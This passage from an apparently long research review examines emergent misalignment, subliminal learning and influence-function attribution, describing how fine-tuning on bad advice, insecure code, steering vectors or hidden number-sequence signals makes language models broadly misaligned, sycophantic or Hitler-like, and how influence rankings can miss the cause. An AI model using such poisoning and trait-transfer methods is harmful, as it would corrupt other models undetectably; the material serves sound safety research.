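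Their graphs also use GPT-4o without fine-tuning as the point for 100% correct data, so comparisons with that point combine the effect of errors with the effect of fine-tuning itself. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) avoids this in its mixing experiment by including a control model trained only on the ordinary data.

Dishonesty appears at lower shares than these. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that mixing 1–5% misaligned samples into otherwise clean data was enough to make models substantially dishonest. It also describes severity as falling in proportion to the share of bad data. Strict proportionality would leave only a hundredth of the full effect at a 1% share, so a curve that rises steeply at first and then more slowly fits both findings better.

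### The amount of training

Training on more bad examples usually also takes more steps, so a curve of misalignment against the number of bad examples may partly reflect longer training. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of the career advice was enough to cause emergent misalignment, but Domingues and colleagues include only datasets with at least 4,000 examples in their benchmark, so that a weak result is less likely to be due to too little data.

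In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested models at successive points during fine-tuning. Broad misalignment emerged late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. This may help explain why a single pass through 1% of the career advice caused so little misalignment.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found a more gradual relationship, in which misalignment in most cases rose logarithmically as training loss fell. The researchers also tried 29 learning-rate schedules, on one model and one kind of data, and none gave better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. If this holds more widely, datasets of different sizes are best compared at the same training loss, as well as at the same number of steps.

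### The variety of the bad examples

The amount of bad data matters less if the examples can substitute for one another. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied how far misalignment carries over between kinds of data. They combined three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one combination at a time, and tested it on all twelve.

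Misalignment transferred more strongly to other domains than to other tasks. A model trained on bad tutoring in one domain, for example, also tutored badly in the others, but the effect was usually weaker when the task changed. Advice and tutoring were an exception and transferred strongly to each other, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. Models also gave more misaligned answers to prompts that left more room for a coherent harmful answer, such as an open question about a risky investment, than to prompts that left less, such as a request to summarise a passage of mathematics.

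Some of these effects are too large to be additive. Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time before the harmful fine-tuning, and 81% to 86% of the time after training on any one of four combinations. Each combination alone adds at least 74 percentage points, so the effects of any two cannot sum without exceeding 100%. The effects must therefore be largely redundant in percentage points. Askin and colleagues did not train on several combinations together, which would show whether they are also redundant on other scales.

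Researchers studied task difficulty in an artificial language, using a small model they trained from scratch. Every task had two coherent answers, and they designated one as misaligned. The better the model had learned a task, the more widely misalignment spread from it to other domains. The comparison covered only six tasks. Hard tasks were also harder to misalign in the first place, and the trend was weaker after adjusting for this.

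Pretraining also changed the effect of the fine-tuning data. On the hardest task, misalignment in other domains roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%, when the share of misaligned answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. The influence of a fine-tuning example can therefore depend on the pretraining data, which a ranking of examples within the fine-tuning set would not show.

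Good answers seem to be more interchangeable than bad ones. Further training on good answers from almost any single combination brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Wang and colleagues similarly found that 120 examples of secure code realigned a model trained on insecure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that such rapid recovery is highly sensitive to superficial properties of the data. After the researchers controlled for one of these properties, their models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment.

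A second bad dataset may add the least when it pushes a model in the same internal direction as the first. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the directions that OLMo learned from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether variety makes a fixed amount of bad data more harmful. Nadaf used one model, Qwen2.5-14B, and about 230,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of bad data from four domains, and measured the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Training on the mixture raised this log-probability by 128 nats. Training a separate adapter on each domain and adding the four adapters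 together raised it by about 116.

Nadaf calls the difference superadditive, but measures it against merged adapters rather than the sum of the separate effects. The published figures imply that training on one domain's part of the data alone gave about 118 nats, so the sum for all four would be around 470. Compared with that sum, the domains are highly redundant. Much of this redundancy may have little to do with misalignment, since a benign mixture of the same size and variety raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 115 nats.

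The sign of the result also depends on the query, and the mixture scores lower than the merged adapters when the query is the gap between misaligned and aligned answers. A judge marked 26.9% of the mixture-trained model's answers as misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on a single domain, but the difference was not statistically significant. A mixture of only code and finance reached 41.0%. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that variety itself increases misalignment.

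### Misalignment from a single example

One example can be enough to cause broad misalignment if researchers use it to find a steering vector rather than to fine-tune the model. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it generates an answer, leaving its parameters unchanged. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) adjusted a steering vector for Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B until the model was more likely to complete one particular web-server program with malicious code.

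The vector also changed answers to questions unrelated to code. When it was optimised on code that lets an attacker run commands on the server, 17 of 100 answers about whom to invite to a dinner party mentioned Hitler. When it was optimised on code that leaks account information, 27 of 100 answers about ruling the world contained the string "surveil". The unsteered model's answers contained neither term.

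The result has several limits. Dunefsky had to add another vector to stop the model from refusing, although that vector alone caused much less misalignment. Code that was less blatantly malicious did not seem to work. Stronger steering eventually made the model talk about code and hacking again, whatever the question. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) later used vectors from narrow tasks to produce broad misalignment in several model families, but the severity and stability of the misalignment varied considerably.

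The original emergent misalignment study seems to conflict with this, since it found that a diverse dataset was crucial. In a comment on Dunefsky's post, one of its authors suggested a way to reconcile the results. Fine-tuning can lower the loss by memorising a few examples, so the data must be varied enough to make a general change in behaviour the easier solution. A single steering vector lacks the capacity to memorise examples. Dunefsky largely agreed, but added that the optimisation targeted a set probability for the malicious code rather than maximising it, which may also have prevented memorisation.

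The steering experiment therefore shows that one blatant example is enough to find a harmful direction in the model. It doesn't show that fine-tuning on that example would have the same effect, or that the example would matter much in a dataset of thousands. Dunefsky obtained broad misalignment from each of four pieces of malicious code. If fine-tuning worked the same way, training on all four would add little to training on one.

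## Behaviour whose cause is spread over many examples

A dataset can produce a behaviour that none of its examples would produce alone. Thousands of examples may each push the model slightly in the same direction. Each may give a clue to a fact that no single example states. Or the examples may shift the model into a character it had already learned, which brings behaviours that the examples never show. These processes can overlap, but they lead to different predictions about how the effects of examples combine.

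### Many weak pushes

The best evidence for weak pushes comes from subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that show no visible sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
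2. Discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

The student names cats more often than the original model does, although it trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues passed on misalignment in the same way. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model.

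Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction acts much like a steering vector. It shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the probabilities of the numbers. Fine-tuning on those numbers then shifts the student's activity in a similar direction. Resetting the student's activity along that direction to its value in the original model removed over half of the preference for cats. They also found that the gradient on the teacher's data has a small but consistent component in the teacher's direction.

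With enough examples, a small consistent push can outweigh much larger random variation. Suppose each example pushes the model 0.02 units towards the trait on average, with random variation of about 1 unit. After $n$ examples, the consistent part is $0.02n$, while the random part is only about $\sqrt{n}$. The two are equal at 2,500 examples, and at 10,000 the consistent part is twice as large. Yet almost half of the examples push the model away from the trait, and ranking the examples by the size of their push would mostly reflect chance.

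The particular sequences the student sees may matter little. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's data with synthetic sequences. The researchers counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then filled in answers from the original model with numbers drawn at those frequencies. In three cases, the synthetic data kept 92%, 46% and 40% of the transfer. Much of the transfer therefore came from number frequencies, which are a property of the whole dataset rather than of any single sequence.

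Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, asked why the effect usually takes tens of thousands of examples. They gave the teacher a known steering vector and measured how closely the student's learned vector matched it. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every next token recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, but one trained only on the numbers the teacher sampled fell well short even with tens of thousands. A few hundred sequences therefore contained enough information about the trait, and the rest mainly averaged out the randomness of sampling. Drawing more answers to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts.

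Near the original model, the average push on the student's vector $\Delta_S$ is approximately

$$F(\Delta_T - \Delta_S) - \bar\xi_N.$$

Here $\Delta_T$ is the teacher's vector, the matrix $F$ measures how strongly each direction affects the predicted numbers, and $\bar\xi_N$ is the noise from the teacher's random choices, whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of training tokens $N$. The first update averages the examples' gradients, so their contributions to it add up. Later updates gradually recover the directions that barely affect the numbers, but they also magnify the noise in those directions. Training for too long on a small dataset therefore makes the student's vector worse. With 500 sequences the error was lowest after 100 updates, and with 8,000 it was lowest after 880, so the benefit of extra examples depends on how long training lasts.

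Weak pushes also occur in ordinary text. *Beyond Owls* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer general instructions. A student model trained on these answers became better at counting letters. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) reproduced a method that finds weak pushes in existing preference data. The method scores each pair of answers by how much an instruction to love owls would strengthen a model's preference for the accepted answer over the rejected one. Training on the top-scoring 5% of pairs made a small OLMo model mention owls more often. Since the method scores each pair separately, its success suggests that these pushes add up without depending heavily on one another.

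### Concentration within examples

A cause can be spread over many examples but concentrated in a few tokens of each. Zur and colleagues argue in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) that some numbers are linked to particular animals inside the model. Telling Qwen 2.5 7B that it loved the number linked to an animal made it more likely to favour that animal. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning worked for 7. If these links explained subliminal learning, the examples containing linked numbers would cause most of the effect, and ranking the examples could find them.

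However, Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that the effect persists without the linked numbers. They traced it to rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next numbers. Nief and colleagues report that masking these positions during training eliminates the effect. Scoring individual tokens might therefore reveal a fairly small set of causes even when scoring whole examples reveals none.

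### Thresholds in subliminal learning

Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, report a sharp threshold at about 250 examples. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 to correct users' false statements and another to agree with them (sycophancy). They then trained copies of the corrective model on 100 to 8,000 number sequences generated by the sycophantic model. At 250 sequences, the sycophancy rate rose by more than 50 percentage points to about 94%, and it stayed within about ten points of that level with larger numbers of sequences.

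The evidence for a threshold is weak. The only smaller dose tested was 100 examples, so the rate could have risen steadily between 100 and 250. More examples also meant more training. The judge was a small model that measures how similar two sentences are, and turning its scores into a yes-or-no verdict can make a gradual change look like a jump. The control models were trained on numbers from the original GPT-2, and most of them also did worse on public benchmarks, so some of the wider damage came from training on numbers at all.

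Feng observed a sudden jump in how often a model named cats, but the jump probably came from the measurement. During full fine-tuning on 500,000 number sequences, the model almost never named cats for the first thousand steps, even though the probability it assigned to "cat" rose smoothly from the start. The test discarded improbable words before choosing an answer, so it couldn't detect the preference until "cat" became probable enough to pass the cut-off.

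There is no fixed number of examples at which subliminal learning begins. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest in LoRA adapters of intermediate size, and neither they nor Blank and colleagues found it with full fine-tuning. Feng produced it with every adapter size and with full fine-tuning by adjusting the learning rate and using more data, up to a million examples. Repeating examples was much less effective than adding new ones. For large adapters, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes over 25,800, although the 40 passes covered almost eight times as many sequences in total.

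The test prompt matters too, as it did for models trained on insecure code. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training data, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model. An influence query without the training prompt would therefore have little of this preference to trace back to training examples.

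Training on only 295 examples of bad career advice made a model misaligned. Subliminal learning usually needs far more examples, so each piece of bad advice probably pushes a model towards misalignment much more strongly than a number sequence pushes it towards a love of cats.

### Facts that no single example states

Language models can infer a fact from training documents that each reveal only part of it, an ability known as out-of-context reasoning. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues demonstrated this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) by fine-tuning a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris without having any of the distances in its prompt or writing out its reasoning. Models trained on single coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased, and models trained on individual inputs and outputs of a function could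 define the function. The ability was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

Each clue of this kind can be necessary when there are only a few and redundant when there are many. On a flat map, one exact distance places the city on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third usually leaves only one. An ideal reasoner with a hundred distances could lose any one of them and still find the city, so every leave-one-out effect would be zero. A language model presumably needs far more than three distances, but the pattern could be similar.

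Clues can also combine without their effects interacting. Suppose an ideal reasoner must decide whether a coin is fair or lands heads 70% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of bias by 1.4 and each tail multiplies them by 0.6, whatever the other flips show, so the effects add on the log-odds scale. If the reasoner starts with even odds, seven heads in ten flips raise them to only about 2 to 1, while 70 heads in 100 flips raise them to about 3,700 to 1, even though no single flip is decisive.

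In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned models on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact identified Hitler, but the models adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. This is the strongest evidence that harmless examples can cause misalignment through what they jointly imply. Fine-tuning on random subsets of 10, 30 or 60 of the facts would show how many are needed and whether some can replace others.

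Training may combine clues from many examples into one inference through small shifts in the model's internal activity. Blank and colleagues cite studies that link both out-of-context reasoning and emergent misalignment to single directions in that activity. If each clue shifts the model a little further along such a direction, the clues' effects may add up inside the model, even though their shared implication appears only in the whole dataset.

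### Shifting into an existing character

Rosser and Lee provide the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can bring out behaviours that depend little on any particular examples. They started from OLMo 3 7B after pretraining and mid-training, a further stage of 100 billion tokens that focused on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data used to turn OLMo into an assistant.

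They studied seven behaviours:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning towards liberal views
- leaning towards the views of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the model's answers. They then scored every training example with four kinds of method. The first used EK-FAC influence scores. The second compared the change in the model's internal activity on each example with the change on questions that draw out the behaviour. The third used a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in the model's internal activity. In the fourth, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and judged whether it might encourage the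 behaviour indirectly.

Removing the top-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and retraining was generally no better than removing the same number at random, except for refusal. The result for validating feelings is especially surprising. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", so the top tenth could easily have included all of them. Yet removing it did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid. In one case, filtering with the probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant, and its other behaviours were also close to those of the starting model.

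For one behaviour, "presenting both sides", the researchers also ranked the examples with the language-model judge and used the ranking to remove data in steps. The behaviour declined as the dataset shrank, but no faster than when they removed examples at random. This would happen if every example contributed equally and the contributions added up, but also if the model simply needed enough training to become an assistant.

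Training on a narrow part of the data is a better test of these possibilities. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, and nearly all the broad behaviours returned. Bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full mixture, and refusal did not increase. If the behaviours had come from examples that displayed them, training on coding problems should have produced little political opinion or balanced argument.

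In every test, refusal differed from behaviour whose cause is spread over many examples. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced refusal, and adding the top quarter to the coding data restored it. A separate test that added a random quarter instead would show whether those particular examples mattered or whether any data other than code would have the same effect. Still, the simplest explanation is that the model learned to refuse mainly from examples of refusal.

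Many of the other behaviours were already present before fine-tuning. The starting model often strayed from the question and gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. When the researchers began its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, its behaviour was closer to the fine-tuned model's. For some behaviours, this removed the difference entirely. A difference remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that were weaker after training on code.

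The experiments used a much less complete assistant than the published OLMo model, which gives usable answers 98% of the time. A model that gives fewer usable answers has fewer chances to show any behaviour, so a failed training run can look like successful filtering.

Rosser and Lee removed the marks for bold text from the training data and found that the model used bold as often as before. But a commenter on their post reported a quick replication in which removing the marks did reduce the use of bold, provided they were removed from the right data and not just the coding examples. The commenter's starting model also used bold much more often than Rosser and Lee's, perhaps because the test questions differed.

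### The emergent misalignment control

Removing examples can fail because the scores are poor, so Rosser and Lee also tested their methods on a dataset in which they knew which examples were bad. They used the earlier mixture of 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, and each method removed half of the 12,000 examples. The prediction in the table assumes that each piece of risky advice adds an equal share of the original 18.72%, or about 0.003 percentage points.

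| Removal method | Bad examples left | Bad share of remaining data | Additive prediction | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 50% | 18.72% | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 | 50% | 9.30% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 29% | 5.46% | 12.15% |
| Internal activity | 1,942 | 32% | 6.06% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 24% | 4.42% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 3% | 0.51% | 0.00% |
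| Known labels | 0 | 0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Removing examples at random lowered the rate by only about half as much as it would have if the examples' effects were additive. But the share of bad examples hardly changed, so if only that share mattered, the rate should not have fallen.

Effects that are additive but unequal don't fit the results well either. The 4,249 examples removed using EK-FAC would have to account for only 6.57 points, and the 1,751 that remained for 12.15. Each remaining example would then contribute, on average, about 4.5 times as much as each removed one, so a method meant to find the most influential examples would have systematically missed them.

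Redundancy more plausibly explains part of this result, because a few thousand bad examples may cause most of the misalignment that the full 6,000 cause. But redundancy by itself can't explain the gap between EK-FAC and the activity-based ranking. Either EK-FAC left the more harmful advice in the training data, as suggested earlier, or the ordinary conversations that each method removed also mattered. A cleaner test would remove only bad advice, keeping all 6,000 ordinary conversations and the same number of training steps.

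The language-model judge and the probe worked well in the control, so their failure on the broad behaviours is informative. EK-FAC's failure is less informative because it did little better than random removal even in the control. With 800 answers per condition, the sampling error on the difference between the rates for EK-FAC and random removal is almost as large as the difference itself.

The control was also an easier task, because half of its examples were harmful financial advice, which a language model can recognise by reading it. So the control doesn't show that the judge could find examples that encourage a behaviour without displaying it.

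### Rival explanations

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their results. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through the small effects of almost all the data, or it may bring out assistant characters that the model learned during mid-training. They lean towards the second. Mid-training had already included data that OLMo's developers later used to build part of the fine-tuning set.

To test this, the researchers repeated some of the experiments on a version of OLMo without mid-training, which needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. In this model, removing high-scoring examples worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, and training on a narrow part of the data reproduced the full set of behaviours less well. Both changes would be expected if mid-training had supplied the character. But ordinary pretraining text may also contain assistant-like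 dialogue, so this model may already have had one before fine-tuning.

In the discussion, a co-author of work on a related effect called phantom transfer suggested combining the explanations. In that work, a trait persisted even after the removal of every example that seemed likely to convey it. The commenter proposed that features scattered throughout the text, in ways people can't interpret, make a character more prominent, and that the trait comes with that character. On this view, a preference for Catholicism and a habit of using bold could both come from characters.

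One co-author of the post disagreed about phantom transfer and suspected that each example carries a faint meaning. They suggested that an expert on Catholicism might notice that every document slightly favours it. The difference matters for filtering, because a better reader could find a faint meaning, but no reader could find a trace that exists only inside one model.

*Subliminal Learning Across Models* supports the idea that faint meaning in the text transmits some traits. Its experiments used normal-looking text to pass positive sentiment about Catholicism, the United Kingdom and Stalin between different model families, and some of that text was still loosely associated with its subject. Training on pro-Stalin data sometimes made a model favour Lenin instead, which is easier to explain by related meanings than by accidental patterns in one model's numbers. The original experiments with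 numbers seldom worked across models, so both kinds of signal probably exist.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about which model has to write the training data. Researchers could test these predictions by training two teachers from the same model, one with a strong habit of some broad behaviour, such as presenting both sides, and one without it. Both teachers would answer the same coding problems, and each student would train on one teacher's answers. Some students would start from the teachers' model and others from a model in a different family.

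| Explanation | Teacher has the habit, same model | Teacher has the habit, different model | Teacher lacks the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces specific to one model | Student acquires it | Student does not | Student does not |
| Faint meaning in each example | Student acquires it | Student acquires it | Student does not |
| Character the student already had | Student acquires it | Only if that model had the character | Student acquires it |

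The last column is the most informative. If training on code written by a teacher without the habit still makes students present both sides, the habit must come from the student. Replacing or filtering examples would then have little effect, though changing the starting model might have a large one. If students pick up the habit only from the teacher that has it, something in the training data transmits it, and students from a different model family can be used to test whether this transmission is specific to one model.

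More than one explanation may be partly right, so the size of each difference matters as well as its direction. For example, students might present both sides in 10% of their answers before fine-tuning, 60% after training on one teacher's code, and 45% after training on the other's. The teacher's habit would then account for 15 of the 50 points gained, and fine-tuning on code, regardless of who wrote it, would account for the other 35.

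## Whether a flat influence ranking is evidence of a diffuse cause

A flat ranking, in which no small set of examples stands out, could mean that many examples each contribute a little to the behaviour. An inaccurate scoring method can also give a flat ranking, whatever the cause. Even an accurate method can give one when only a few examples are responsible, if those examples can substitute for one another.

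### Measuring flatness

One measure of flatness is the share of the total score that the top 1% or 10% of examples hold. Another is the effective number of examples,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i |s_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of example $i$. If 100 examples have equal scores, the effective number is 100. If one example holds half the total and the other 99 split the rest equally, it is about 4. Grosse and colleagues apply an equivalent measure to the tokens within a training sequence. They treat a high-scoring sequence as probably spurious if its influence comes from fewer than about 2.25 effective tokens.

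The effective number can be high even when a single example in a large dataset causes the behaviour. Suppose one of 6,000 examples causes all of it, and every score has a random error with a standard deviation of one-fifth of that example's true score. That example would usually still rank first, but the effective number would be about 3,810, compared with 3,820 if the scores were nothing but error. The highest scores are therefore worth checking alongside any summary of them.

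An estimator whose scores are pure noise can also produce a very flat ranking. If the scores are normally distributed errors around zero, the effective number of examples is 64% of the dataset, and the top 1% of examples by absolute score account for only 3.6% of the total absolute score.

Negative scores complicate both measures. As explained earlier, influence scores sum to roughly zero when training has reached the lowest loss, so a share of the net total means little. Using absolute values, or only the positive scores, avoids this problem but counts effects that cancel. Suppose one example scores +10, a hundred score +1 and another hundred score −1. If the effects are additive, the small ones cancel and the net effect comes from a single example. But that example accounts for only 9% of the positive total, and the effective number calculated from absolute values is 147. Grosse and colleagues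 suspect that leaving out negative scores made influence look less concentrated than it was in their results, and they know of no good correction.

Normalisation can also hide a highly influential example. Gradient cosine similarity, which Paulo and colleagues used for most of their comparisons between models, ignores the length of each gradient. Suppose 100 examples have gradients that align equally well with the query, but one gradient is 99 times as long as each of the others. Without normalisation, that example accounts for half the total score and the effective number is about 4, but normalising makes all the scores equal and raises the effective number to 100.

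Normalisation can also push trivial text to the top of an influence ranking. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on Wikipedia and ranked the sentences that might have taught the models particular facts. Among the top ten sentences for each fact, 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

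### How concentrated influence is in language models

Influence can be very unequal and still come from thousands of examples. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of pretraining sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence on a 22-billion-parameter model, depending on the query. If the influences were normally distributed noise, the top 1% would account for about 7%. But they scanned millions of sequences, so the top 1% still contained tens of thousands.

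The size of the scores also pointed to a diffuse cause. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the model's answer by 1. In a larger, 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted. The answers contained much more information than a score of 1 represents, so they concluded that many sequences had contributed collectively.

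Individual examples can have lower influence scores even when the top examples hold a larger share of the total influence. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) scored five million pretraining documents for their influence on answers to factual and mathematical questions. Relative to the amount of information in each answer, individual documents usually had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones. But in the larger of the two models tested (35 billion parameters), the top documents held a slightly larger share of the influence on the mathematical answers. Ruis and colleagues warn that this may be noise, because the top document for the mathematical question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

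They also considered whether their sample was missing the most important documents, which would make each scored document look unimportant. They think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to many of the intermediate steps, and these documents did not rank near the top. Fine-tuning sets are usually small enough to score every example, which removes this problem unless the cause lies in pretraining.

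Some methods assume that few examples matter. One is *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026), which estimated how training on random subsets changes a model's predictions and then inferred a score for each example, with a penalty on the total size of the scores that set many of them to zero. For pretraining data, the median query had only 53 to 56 examples with non-zero scores, out of more than a million. On three fine-tuning datasets, the top 10% of examples held 80% to 90% of the influence, and the median query had about 17,000 to 36,000 examples with non-zero scores. The method could not have shown that millions of examples contributed equally, even if they had.

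### The argument from a flat ranking

The argument that a flat ranking shows a diffuse cause has three premises:

- The scores track the real effects of removing single examples.
- No score is large.
- The behaviour comes from this dataset.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that an example with a small effect on its own is only a small part of the cause. This assumption fails when examples are redundant or when the effect has a threshold.

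#### Inaccurate scores

Experiments with a known cause show how often influence scores miss it. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence with a certain grammatical feature from the training data and retrained the model. They kept only the test sentences that the original model got right and the retrained one got wrong, so the removed sentences were very likely responsible. They checked how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences had the feature. The best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for sentences with reflexive pronouns, such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the figure was at most 35%.

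Some of the misses may not have been errors, since many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the feature, and a model might learn something about "The boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues also used a single training seed. Still, if a method puts the known source in only three of the top ten places, a flat ranking from that method is weak evidence that no such source exists.

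Dagli and colleagues ran a stricter test by adding problems from a mathematics benchmark to ordinary web text. The fine-tuned models solved 82% to 90% of these leaked problems and only about 10% to 12% of the others, so the leaked copies were clearly the cause. For one model, they used LoGRA, a gradient-based method, to look for the training copies of 45 leaked problems. It ranked 15 in the top 0.2%. It gave large negative scores to another 12, implying that each had made the model worse at the problem it contained, and scored the remaining 18 near zero.

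Planted examples can be hard to find in fine-tuning data too. In *f-INE* (2025), biased instructions added to a fine-tuning set made a model's answers about Joe Biden more negative. LESS, an existing gradient-based method, ranked 44% of the biased instructions in the top fifth of the dataset, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The paper's new method ranked over 60% there.

The closest test for emergent misalignment used a mixture of half good and half bad advice. EK-FAC scores separated the two with an AUC of 0.92, meaning a random piece of bad advice outranked a random piece of good advice 92% of the time. If the scores separated them equally well when only 1% of the data was bad, and the scores for good and bad advice were both normally distributed with the same spread, about 30% of the bad advice would rank in the top 1%. Chance would put only 1% of it there, but most of the bad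 advice would still rank lower.

#### A badly chosen query

Influence scores can be accurate for the query and still miss the cause of the behaviour. In the grammar experiments, ranking training sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence worked fairly well for some features. It was not enough for reflexive pronouns or for words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative. For those, the researchers had to subtract the influence on a nearly identical incorrect sentence to cancel out what the two sentences had in common.

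The query in the career-advice experiments includes a similar contrast. Without it, every piece of advice could get about the same score just for being advice in English, and the ranking would be flat for a reason unrelated to misalignment.

#### Redundant examples and thresholds

Even when leave-one-out effects are measured perfectly, they can fail to reveal that a small group of examples is responsible, as in the earlier dataset where either of two examples could cause the whole behaviour. The same can happen when a behaviour appears only above a threshold. Suppose it needs at least 10 of a particular 20 examples, and all 20 are in a dataset of 6,000. All 6,000 leave-one-out effects are then zero, although the cause is confined to a third of one per cent of the data.

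#### Near-identical examples

The effective number counts examples, not the different things they teach. Suppose a dataset has 6,000 examples with equal scores, of which 3,000 are paraphrases of one answer and 3,000 are unrelated answers. The effective number is 6,000, but it falls to 4 if we count the paraphrases as one item with their combined score. Both numbers are correct, but an investigator who wants to know what kind of advice caused the misalignment needs the second.

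Even the combined score may be much smaller than the effect of removing all the paraphrases, because they are likely to be redundant.

#### A behaviour the model already had

If a model already showed the behaviour before fine-tuning, the influence ranking may be flat because none of the examples taught it. This was probably true of several of the assistant behaviours that Rosser and Lee studied. This explanation fits the career-advice results poorly, because that model was rarely misaligned before fine-tuning. But the model may still have had a hidden tendency towards misalignment that almost any bad advice would bring out. In that case, the examples would trigger the behaviour, but much of its content would come from earlier training.

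### How much a flat ranking should change an investigator's mind

The value of a flat ranking depends on how likely the same ranking would be if a few examples were responsible. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that a diffuse cause and a concentrated one are equally likely, and that there is a 30% chance that the scoring method is good. The probabilities below are invented:

- If the cause is diffuse, either kind of method gives a flat ranking 95% of the time.
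- If the cause is concentrated, a good method gives a flat ranking 5% of the time and a weak method 95% of the time.
- A good method finds a planted culprit 90% of the time and a weak method 10% of the time.

If the method has not been tested, a concentrated cause would give a flat ranking with probability $0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.95 = 0.68$. A flat ranking therefore raises the probability of a diffuse cause from 50% to only $0.95/(0.95+0.68) \approx 58\%$. The table shows how planting culprits changes this second probability, if the tests are independent.

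| Result of the test | Probability that the method is good | Probability of a diffuse cause, given a flat ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 30% | 58% |
| Method misses a planted culprit | 5% | 51% |
| Method finds one planted culprit | 79% | 80% |
| Method finds two planted culprits | 97% | 93% |

Most of the evidence for a diffuse cause comes from testing the influence method. Without that test, a flat ranking is weak evidence, and if the method has failed the test, the ranking is almost no evidence.

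Planting single culprits does not show whether a method can find redundant ones. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a concentrated cause consists of redundant examples, which even a good method would miss 95% of the time. Even if the investigator were certain that the method was good, it would still give a flat ranking for 32% of concentrated causes, and the probability of a diffuse cause could not rise above about 75%. To do better, the investigator would have to plant a group of interchangeable culprits and check whether the method finds them.

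### Why an uneven ranking does not prove that a few examples are responsible

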